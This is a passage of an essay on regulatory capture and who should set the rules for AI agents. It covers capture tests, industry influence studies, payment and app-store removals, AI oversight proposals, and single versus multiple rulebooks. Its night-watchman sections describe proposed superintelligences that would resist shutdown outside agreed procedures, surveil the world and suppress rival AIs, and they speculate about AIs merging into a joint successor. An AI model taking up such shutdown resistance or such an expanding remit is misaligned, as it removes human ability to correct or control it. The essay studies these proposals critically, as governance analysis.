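Carpenter and Moss use the example of cotton dust to show what the test rules out. Large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on the dust once they had paid to comply with it. One economist concluded that the firms valued the limit because it helped keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might have survived because the public supported it, or because American laws are hard to change.

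The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that probably no case would pass this test without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the airline regulator that Stigler criticised comes closest, but even there they find the proof incomplete. A test that requires proof of intent will miss some real capture, because companies seldom write down that they are acting against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are now more common than missed cases.

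They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. A fraud ban that let the largest providers off lightly would be weakly captured, and scrapping it would help fraudsters. So evidence of capture doesn't by itself show that a rulebook should not exist. But the five-step argument is about power, so intent matters less. A ban that stops a family's agent from posting a clean air price limits the family equally whether a haulage company lobbied for it or an official made an honest mistake.

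### Seventeen interviews and 100 news articles

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues looked for signs of capture in American AI policy when little such policy existed. They report 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

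| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status of company leaders and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about rules that were too weak or missing than about rules written to shut out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. One expert thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

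The interviewees were not a random sample, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The table may also have suggested answers to them. The counts show which channels informed outsiders considered important in early 2024, but don't measure how much influence any channel had. Nobody in 2024 suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of a future regulator, but by the summer of 2026 the heads of two leading laboratories were publicly proposing different structures.

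*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances in 100 press articles, all published around the time of the EU AI Act's negotiation or one of three international AI summits. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. A company that argues against a regulation is trying to influence policy, but it may be sincere and even right. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances are evidence of attempts to influence policy but don't establish that those attempts succeeded.

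Both studies dealt mainly with industries that escape regulation, while critics of a shared rulebook fear too much regulation. The two dangers can occur together. Suppose the fraud ban exempted "recommendations made in the ordinary course of the provider's business". A provider could then have its agents push its partners' hotels, while independent hotels that exaggerated their sea views would still break the rule.

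### A campaign, a card network and two game shops

A pressure group can get a rule imposed without going through a legislature by persuading a company that many others depend on. In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter to payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The group asked them to stop handling payments for Steam and itch.io, two online game shops, because the shops sold games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse.

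Within days, Steam removed many games and added a rule against content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io hid all its adult works from its search and browsing pages, including many that nobody had complained about. It said it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments. It later made free adult works visible again while it looked for payment companies that would handle the paid ones.

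Collective Shout, Mastercard and Valve gave different accounts of who had decided this. Collective Shout said it had objected only to games about sexual violence and abuse, and had gone to the payment companies because Steam ignored it. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly. Valve said the payment processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage Mastercard's reputation.

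These accounts are compatible. Mastercard could write a broad rule without looking at any games and leave banks and processors to work out what it covered. The banks and processors would be blamed for a scandal but not for a lost sale, so they had reason to read the rule strictly. The shops needed their payment services and had to accept that reading. A developer whose lawful game was removed had no obvious place to appeal, since each company could say another was responsible.

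Collective Shout had as much right to campaign as anyone, and payment companies have good reason to avoid handling money for illegal material. But a few card networks handle much of the world's online trade, and personal agents would pay through the same networks. Even without a shared rulebook, a rule that one network adopts to protect its reputation could stop nearly every agent from making a purchase that the law and the agent's provider allow.

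### An app that one company could remove

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US immigration officers to nearby users. Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said the Justice Department had demanded its removal that day and Apple had complied. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks.

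Bondi argued that the app put officers in danger just for doing their jobs. A gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas the week before, and officials said he had searched for apps that track officers. Joshua Aaron, ICEBlock's developer, compared it to map apps that warn drivers of speed traps and said the Constitution protected it as speech. He sued Bondi and other officials that December.

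No court had ruled that the app was illegal, and Congress had passed no law against it. The government didn't need either, because most iPhone users can install apps only through Apple's App Store. European politicians had also got results without a new law in 2016, when the threat of legislation helped persuade platforms to share the terrorism database that GIFCT now runs. People who had already installed ICEBlock could keep it, but they would have lost it if Apple had blocked it through a remotely updated rule for agents.

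American law limits this kind of pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies to do so. The public statements don't settle whether Apple was coerced or persuaded. Bondi called it a demand, while Apple described the decision as its own. A company that depends on government decisions about tariffs, contracts and mergers may comply before anyone threatens it, and this kind of pressure is very hard to prove in court.

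### A referee paid by the players

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that the laboratories would fund the body, which would examine models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the models became too dangerous.

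Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a non-profit organisation funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE. Hassabis would have private companies supply most of the computing equipment and technical staff for testing. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

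The board would gain power over which models reach the public, and the companies that lent it staff and machines would gain influence over how it judged them. Stigler would have expected the large laboratories to use such a body against newcomers, as he thought the airlines had used their regulator. The defence is that nobody else has the equipment or the people, and that tests by officials who don't understand the models would protect no one. The proposal also covers only the few most powerful models, so it would leave most small competitors alone. No one could yet show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the proposal has not changed any policy.

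Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, with a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other laboratory heads, and hoped to have the watchdog working before the end of the year. He said the other leaders broadly agreed with him. They may agree because they see the same danger, but it also means that the companies to be regulated were helping to choose their kind of regulator.

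An executive order of June 2026 gave the government its own role in testing AI models, through classified benchmarks. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the government published a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, attackers would learn what to ask for, and developers could train their models to pass. But officials who run a secret test gain the power to judge a model on grounds that the public can't check. Judges or independent inspectors with security clearance could check those grounds if the law gave them access.

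### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government showed its power over released models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

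The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a small weakness, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

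Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known things it didn't share. A model that is very good at finding security flaws could do irreversible damage, which is a reason to suspend first and investigate afterwards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the order. It describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

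The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted 18 days and that a group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

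The government thus obtained new conditions on a company's models without a new law. It was in a position like that of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter, who can ask for more when refusal would leave the other side worse off. Anthropic had more reason to accept the terms each day that Fable 5 stayed off. The commitments may well have made the models safer, but an official could have used the same power to get something less defensible.

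Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### Who may influence a model

Anthropic also drafted a confidential bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Organisations that evaluated models would not need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety campaigners thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

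The draft would have moved power from officials and state legislatures to judges, and made it harder to stop a developer. A company that writes the rules for its own industry in private is close to what Stigler described. But the requirement to convince a court would also have prevented an order like the one in June, which came without detailed reasons. The same clause can shield an industry from regulation and protect the public from arbitrary government, so knowing who drafted it is not enough to judge its effects.

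Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the opposite question of how much power a developer keeps over a model it has sold. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

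The ruling strengthened the Pentagon's position against suppliers that want to keep limits on their products. The ruling's defenders can argue that an army should not depend on a tool whose maker might change it during a war. Anthropic's supporters can point to a federal court in California, which found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

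The majority's reasoning matters more to the five-step argument than the result does. The majority treated the company's ability to change how a model behaves as a danger even though the company had not misused it, much as Pettit treats a master who has not yet interfered. A family whose agent runs on someone else's model faces the same danger, with far less bargaining power than the Pentagon. But the government's answer was to remove the company's limits, which would let the government alone decide what the models may do.

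### Remedies that pull against each other

The remedy for capture depends on who has captured the rule authority. To resist capture by an industry, the authority needs money and expertise from outside the companies it regulates. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society, and stricter limits on officials who leave to work for AI companies. None of this would have helped the game developers on Steam, because the campaign that cost them their sales came from outside the industry. The developers needed the payment companies to name the rule they were applying and hear an appeal, or else another way to get paid.

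Protecting the rules from government pressure requires courts that can overrule the government and laws that state when it can act. It also helps if companies publish the demands they receive. Aaron could sue partly because Bondi had announced her demand on the day she made it. But an elected government that changes the rules openly, through legislation, is doing its job rather than capturing them, and people who dislike the result can campaign for a different law.

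Preventing one kind of capture can make another more likely. If taxpayers fund the rule authority, it no longer depends on the industry, but ministers can threaten its budget. Company funding removes that threat but makes the authority depend on the companies it regulates. FINRA's structure is meant to balance these risks, since member firms fund it and a government agency supervises it. Even so, a company and a government that wanted the same thing could still get it. Similarly, requiring payment companies to handle every lawful purchase would weaken groups like Collective Shout, but it would matter more who decides what is lawful.

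Lobbyists, campaigners and officials gain less by taking control of a shared code that nobody can enforce, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, but a provider that profits from fraud can ignore such a code.

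## One rulebook or several

A code that binds even dishonest providers needs an enforcer, but different places can have different enforcers. Step 5 of the argument, that nobody can leave, depends on how many enforcers there are, because people can leave an authority that treats them badly only if it has rivals. The best reason to want a single authority anyway is that one person living under the most lenient rulebook could commit an act destructive enough to kill millions who live under stricter ones.

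### When one breach is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a nuclear bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, physicists would have struggled to keep the secret, because warning a colleague off the discovery would have meant explaining it. Governments could have confiscated glass and searched homes, but among the millions of people able to build a bomb, some would still have used one out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

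Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no dependable mechanism solves global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Devastation here means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

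A little probability shows why partial coverage is not enough. If each of N people has an independent chance p of causing the disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a million people are able to do it and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent a year. A rulebook that stopped 99 per cent of them would leave 10,000 and cut the yearly chance to about 1 per cent, which still adds up to 39 per cent over fifty years. Capable personal agents without a ban on weapons would raise the number of people able to do it, because they could supply skills that their principals lack.

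Bostrom sees little promise in halting technology or changing everybody's motives, which leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. He thinks people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. That condition is demanding, because a technology that destructive would have to exist and no narrower measure could be enough to contain it.

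### A watchman to keep the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes what a single enforcer might look like. An AI alignment researcher wrote this forum post after a week's visit to the research organisation Forethought, which did not endorse it. The name comes from Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. In the post, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would do a similar job among countries. If the watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

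The first duties on the list are to prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. National police would still deal with ordinary murders. To catch someone making a pathogen, the watchman has to observe the world in some detail. It also has to prevent or audit any rival superintelligence, and resist attempts to shut it down outside an agreed procedure. These duties follow fairly directly from the first two, since the watchman can't prevent attacks if someone can blind it, outmatch it or switch it off.

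The later duties don't follow in the same way. The watchman would stop a country from claiming a large part of outer space before people understood what they were giving up. It would also prevent permanent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power, and block "underhanded negotiation tactics" like extortion. A watchman can see whether an army has crossed a border, but whether a threat in a negotiation is underhanded depends on a view of fairness. Most bargaining uses leverage, and a country that threatens to end a trade deal might be a tough negotiator or an extortionist.

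The list therefore grows within one essay from keeping the peace to supervising how countries bargain, without pressure from lobbyists or an emergency. Each addition has a decent reason, since peace is worth much less under a permanent tyranny. Widening the list before anyone has agreed to it is also less worrying than widening it afterwards, because the major powers would have to accept it and could strike items out. But a thoughtful author who set out to design a narrowly limited enforcer still found good uses for its power, which suggests that an enforcer's scope can grow without bad motives.

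A group of people or AIs would decide unclear cases. Alternatively, the watchman could decide them by predicting what a chosen panel would agree on, or by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength. Hobbes would have looked for the sovereign among those who interpret the rules in these cases. Changing or retiring the watchman would take a consensus of the major powers, so people in small countries would have little say.

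One reader's comment under the post points to a deeper difficulty, which is that even a watchman that only forbids violence changes who gets what. Countries can go to war when negotiations fail, and that possibility shapes what each can obtain. If the watchman bans war, something else becomes the fallback, and the choice of fallback matters a great deal, just as the fallback budget does in Romer and Rosenthal's model. On Earth, the fallback could be existing property rights, but space has hardly any, so the watchman's designers would have to decide much of the distribution there in advance.

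The post assumes that researchers have largely solved the problem of making AI do what its designers intend. Its proposal also depends on the major powers being able to verify that nobody has hidden a back door in the watchman. For a world with less trust, the post suggests either an American and a Chinese watchman that oversee different countries, or three systems, one to decide on an action, one to check that it is within the watchman's remit, and one to carry it out. The first option would mean two rulebooks, and the post leaves open what would happen if the two watchmen disagreed about Taiwan.

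### A watchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to a distant future in which people settle other stars. News of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so nobody could rely on punishment afterwards. Forethought would have every departing spacecraft carry a superintelligent watchman strong enough to overpower anyone in the new colony. Each watchman would enforce the same short code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. No new spacecraft could leave the colony without a copy of the watchman.

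The threat to the universe is meant literally. Some physicists think the vacuum of space might be unstable, and that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger a collapse that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. A footnote in Forethought's text cites an estimate of about 25 per cent for the chance that anyone could ever do this on purpose. If it is possible, the formula above implies that someone among billions of colonies with diverging values will almost certainly try.

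This is built-in enforcement on the largest scale anyone has proposed. Local watchmen would all run the same code, much as if every personal agent carried its own copy of the rulebook. The power to write the rules can remain central even when enforcement is local. Forethought would have the watchmen accept updates from "legitimate authorities", so that a vote could add a new prohibition in every star system. The watchmen might also collect taxes for public goods.

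Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, and that one that is too easy to change would invite people to rewrite it for their own ends. Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site. Forethought says no government today should have this kind of power. It hopes engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited tasks, and it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers would enforce only the narrow code.

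That condition is stricter than it looks, because the guarantee Forethought wants depends partly on what voters will do, which nobody can prove in advance. Even with proof that a watchman's software enforces the code and nothing else, the code might not stay narrow. Voters can add prohibitions to it, and a perfectly reliable watchman would enforce them all.

Forethought also describes a trade-off between diversity and security that applies equally to rulebooks on Earth. Suppose each design of watchman has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. If all the colonies use one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all lose their protection at once. With ten independent designs, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent. A single design is safer against the destruction of the universe, because one failure is enough to cause it. But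 if the flaw makes the watchmen oppress the people they guard, ten designs are safer, because most colonies would escape.

A person choosing between one rulebook and several has to decide which of these failures to fear more. The benefit of having several also depends on how independent they are. Ten rule authorities that run on the same underlying model, or answer to the same government, could all fail together.

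### When the other side has a better agent

Another argument for strong central institutions concerns gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use this term for a process in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them influence. In *Position*, they argue that small improvements in AI could cause this without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers giving everyone a loyal AI agent a helpful but insufficient remedy.

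Kulveit's reason is that companies and states will have agents too. At present, a person who sues a large company faces a better legal team, but the company also relies on human brains, and a clever individual can sometimes outwit it. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can buy a stronger model and run it for longer. Kulveit would also bet that it is easier to "upload Google" than a person, meaning that AI can take over a company's reasoning more easily than an individual's. Even if the law limited everyone to equally capable agents, a company's agents would share its goals and information, while millions of personal agents would each pursue something different.

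Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. Project Deal gives the first half of the argument some support, because stronger agents got better prices and their opponents didn't notice, but it didn't involve a company bargaining against individuals. Kulveit says that nobody yet has a good theory of how differences in reasoning power affect what people can get from a negotiation, and that researchers studying the question experimentally had to cut their work to almost nothing for lack of money. One reader replied that agents whose principals share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, which would weaken the company's advantage.

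If Kulveit is right, individuals would be weak in a world of bargaining agents without a capable state. But a state can fund good agents for poor people, or forbid a company to use its size against them, without writing every rule that agents follow, so this argument doesn't settle how many rulebooks there should be. The argument also depends on the state already serving its citizens. If a captured state controlled the rulebook, they would face a stronger opponent than any company.

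### Agents that answer to their users

Krier relies on competition among providers to keep their terms reasonable. This works only if users have agents on their side. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish representatives who act for one party, such as lawyers, from go-betweens who deal with both, such as matchmakers. They expect most agents to be "platform agents" by default, meaning go-betweens that serve the companies that own them. Such an agent could steer its user towards the company's partners and enforce the company's rules on everything the user does online.

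Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" instead, which would work only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in a private, encrypted cloud. An advocate could gather posts from several social networks or combine conversations from different messaging services, making it easier to leave any one of them. Advocates would need capable models that no platform controls, computing power that ordinary people can afford, open technical standards, and regulators who stop platforms from shutting them out. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company selling loyal agents could later switch to building platform agents of its own.

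Stanger would go further and have public libraries, congregations and union branches run much of the system instead of companies. Each would run a small AI for its own community and connect it to the others through open protocols. People would have to prove their identity to use the most dangerous capabilities, but everyone could use the rest. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries. Stanger estimates that a founding federation of 100 to 150 organisations would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

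Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* raises objections that apply to plans like Stanger's. Someone has to pay for a federation's computers, set the standards that let its members connect, and settle their disputes. Voluntary agreement among communities won't provide the money or legal authority to do this. The people who attend community meetings are also often activists and professionals who don't represent their neighbours. Stanger's budget covers the first three years but doesn't specify who would overrule a library that refused to follow the standards.

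The essay's model comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water for centuries. In eastern Spain, local associations share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal that meets on Thursdays outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes between them. Ostrom called such layered arrangements "nested enterprises". Cosmos Institute would leave AI in cancer medicine to oncologists and most other uses of AI to the bodies that know them best. Insurers and licensing boards could also refuse tools they thought unsafe. States would handle only a few matters, such as the theft of powerful models and limits on dangerous capabilities. A known weakness of this arrangement is that a professional body may call an AI tool unsafe to protect its members' fees.

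Baronchelli doubts that anything so orderly will happen by itself. More likely, a handful of platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. People would then have several rulers instead of one, and might be no freer under any of them. Baronchelli would prefer an arrangement like that of existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers. Baronchelli proposes judging it by whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone able to remedy the harm.

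That test matters because agents can settle on common terms that no authority wrote. Baronchelli describes a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. In an experiment by Baronchelli and co-workers, groups of agents developed a strong shared preference for one name over another, although no agent had shown that preference alone. Even with five rulebooks, agents could settle on the same terms, and a person who disliked those terms couldn't escape them by switching rulebooks.

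### Nozick's road to one agency

Several rulebooks might also end up as one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines people without a state who band together to defend their rights and later pay specialised agencies to do it. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel and each agency backs its own. If one agency usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, people move or change agency until a border separates the two groups of clients. If the agencies are evenly matched, they agree on common courts to avoid further fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association.

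Protection agencies produce a single winner because each is useful only if it can prevail against other people's agencies. Most goods don't work this way. A decent car, for example, is no worse when the neighbours buy better ones. As clients join the strongest agency, the weaker ones become less valuable to their remaining clients, who then have more reason to leave. The dominant agency can then forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights by methods it considers unreliable. Others may claim the same right to forbid, but only the strongest agency can act on it. Nozick argued that it must compensate the outsiders by protecting them too, and that doing so makes it a minimal state.

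Providers of AI agents don't use force against one another, so the first two routes need a substitute, which could be refusal to deal. A deal between two agents has to satisfy both their rulebooks, so they can agree only to what both allow. Suppose the family with the asthmatic child moves to a rulebook that allows private air prices, while nine trucks in ten run under one that treats such prices as fraud. The family can then charge only one truck in ten, even though its own rulebook no longer bans the prices.

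A simple model shows when this pressure leaves one survivor. Suppose there are two rulebooks, A and B, and that agents under one can't deal with agents under the other. People's preference for B's rules over A's is spread evenly from −D to D, and being able to deal with everybody would be worth b. If a share x of people use A, membership of A brings dealings worth bx, and membership of B brings dealings worth b(1 − x). People therefore choose A unless they prefer B's rules by more than b(2x − 1), and the share who choose A next time is

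x′ = ½ + (b/D)(x − ½)

Each time people reconsider, A's lead over 50 per cent is multiplied by b/D. With D = 10, b = 15 and a starting share of 60 per cent, A's share grows to 65 per cent, then 72.5, then about 84, and then 100. With b = 5, its share falls from 60 to 55 per cent and keeps falling towards 50. Several rulebooks can last when people care more about the rules than about whom they can reach.

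Nozick's prediction therefore depends heavily on whether agents can deal with each other across rulebooks. If they can, people who switch rulebooks lose fewer partners, so there is less pressure for everyone to join the same one. Email has many providers because users of different providers can write to each other, whereas when messaging apps connected only their own users, one or two large apps tended to dominate each country. Choosing technical standards for agents is as much a political decision as an engineering one, because the standards affect whether a single rulebook wins.

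Nozick's third route, an agreement on common rulings, remains possible even then. Agents under different rulebooks need some shared way to identify one another and settle disputes. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that show who is responsible for an agent and what it can do, along with clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion. They expect that agents could come to need a credential to trade at all. Whoever issued or withdrew credentials would then be a rule authority, with power over agents under every rulebook.

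Kapoor and colleagues don't think clearinghouses would become new platforms, because a platform bundles many functions and a clearinghouse would perform only one. But Cleanfeed also started with one function, and film studios later asked a court to add another. Still, a body that rules only on deals between agents with different rulebooks has less power than one that writes all the rulebooks. The Valencia tribunal, for example, has judged disputes over water for at least five centuries without taking over the canals.

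*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests another way for many authorities to become one. To avoid damaging competition, several highly capable AIs might merge or build a joint successor that represents their combined goals. This is speculation about systems much more independent than today's personal agents, but it suggests that rival watchmen, like the American and Chinese ones, might combine more easily than their makers expected.

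### The price of leaving

The harder it is to leave a rulebook, the less the option to leave protects people. In the street example, suppose a second rulebook would let the family join the street price, worth 7, but switching would take away the equivalent of 2. Leaving is then worth 5. The first authority can push the family from its private price, worth 10, to the street price, but the family will leave if the authority tries to impose the official fee, worth 4. If switching takes away 4, leaving is worth only 3 and the family will put up with the official fee, so an authority that can't stop people leaving may still do well by making it harder.

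One obstacle to switching providers is having to start again with an agent that knows nothing about its user. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users download their conversations since 2023, so Stanger slightly overstates the problem in saying that people can't take the history and corrections they have built up with one provider to another. But a new agent would have to draw the same lessons from those conversations, and its user would have to connect every account again. Kapoor and colleagues expect the knowledge an agent gains over years to make leaving it harder than leaving a website. Stanger compares what is needed to keeping a phone number when changing carriers, and describes people who can't leave as subjects rather than citizens.

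Running an agent at home removes some of this dependence. Stanger reports that Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip in 2026 that can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a laptop. But a vendor that writes the agent's permissions and can revise them still controls what the agent may do, even on the user's own computer.

Shops and websites can also refuse to admit an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that searches for and buys goods on Amazon. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* recounts that Amazon alleged Comet had posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, bypassed systems for blocking bots, and exposed customers' private data to criminals. Perplexity replied that Comet was its user's authorised representative and accused Amazon of bullying.

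Amazon had a reasonable objection to disguised agents, because nobody can hold an agent responsible without knowing whose it is. Chaffer suggests that the principal should decide on whose behalf an agent acts, and the platform should decide where it may act. That leaves the platform with what Chaffer calls bottleneck power. It also creates a problem for honest agents, since a shop can easily turn away an agent that identifies itself. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if those that behave well also had a right of entry.

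Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues for such a right. Amazon was also blocking ChatGPT, and Salesforce had changed its terms to stop the search tool Glean from using data held in Slack, its messaging service. Boulos thinks competition law is a poor remedy because it targets monopolies, and the whole industry blocks outside tools. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan US bill, would make large platforms let outside agents examine the personal data the platforms hold and potentially remove it. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from open access. Still, the blocking is a real obstacle, because switching to a better rulebook does a person little good if online shops block their agent.

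Easy exit has its own drawback for non-principals. Rule-makers competing for principals have a reason to favour them over everyone else, and a swindler would choose the rulebook with the weakest fraud ban. Shipping has long had this problem, because owners can register their ships in countries with lenient rules, and many do. Since 1982, a group of mainly European maritime authorities has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its ports, and inspectors can detain a dangerous ship whatever flag it flies. Owners can still choose their flag, but doing so no longer exempts them from the safety rules of the places they visit. A country could likewise let its residents choose among agents and rulebooks, and apply its own fraud law to any agent that sold them something.

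### Which harms need the same rule everywhere

Where a rule against a harm belongs depends most on how many people one breach can affect and whether anyone can repair the damage.

| What an agent might do | Whom one breach can harm | Can anyone repair it? | Where the rule could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help make a pandemic pathogen | Everyone | No | One ban everywhere |
| Attack a payment network that many countries use | Everyone who depends on it | Partly | A common minimum for all who connect |
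| Add slightly to a global harm such as emissions | Nobody noticeably, unless millions do it | Slowly, if at all | An agreed total, with local choice of means |
| Defraud a buyer | The buyer | Usually, by repayment | A ban in every rulebook, under the law where the buyer lives |
| Send a diesel truck past a child with asthma | One street | Partly, by payment | Local law and bargaining |
| Discuss a topic that one provider avoids | Usually nobody | Nothing to repair | The provider's terms |

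The pathogen is the clearest case for uniformity. A country that allowed its production would endanger people who had no vote there and no way to refuse the risk. Payment can't solve this, for the reasons Krier and Nozick give, and no court could act in time. Vacuum decay belongs in the same category, if it is possible at all. Some of Forethought's other prohibitions don't. A theft of resources in one colony can be very serious without endangering every other colony, and Forethought would accept laxer surveillance for taxes than for threats to the universe.

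Emissions are a danger of the type in which many people each do slight damage and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example of this type is a much worse version of global warming. One person's breach hardly matters, so a rule achieves most of its purpose if 95 per cent of people follow it. Countries could agree on a total and meet their shares through prices, limits or bans in each rulebook. Ostrom took a similar view of climate policy, and thought that cities and regions would learn more by trying different methods in parallel than by all waiting for one treaty.

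Proposals for shared constraints use fraud as their example more than anything else, but a ban on fraud needs less uniformity than they suggest. It has to cover every agent, but its wording, who interprets it and who can amend it can vary from place to place. Countries already define fraud differently and still help one another catch swindlers. If the authority in one country decided that charging an unproven air price was fraud, families elsewhere could go on charging it, and their experience would show whether the ban had been necessary.

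That leaves a short list for a universal rule, but its enforcer could still be powerful. To stop every attempt to make a pathogen, an authority might have to watch every laboratory and read what every agent does, and it could use the same access for nearly anything. Bostrom thinks a general defence against easily used weapons of mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance. For particular dangers, he describes narrower measures, such as checks on the staff of some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines to make it.

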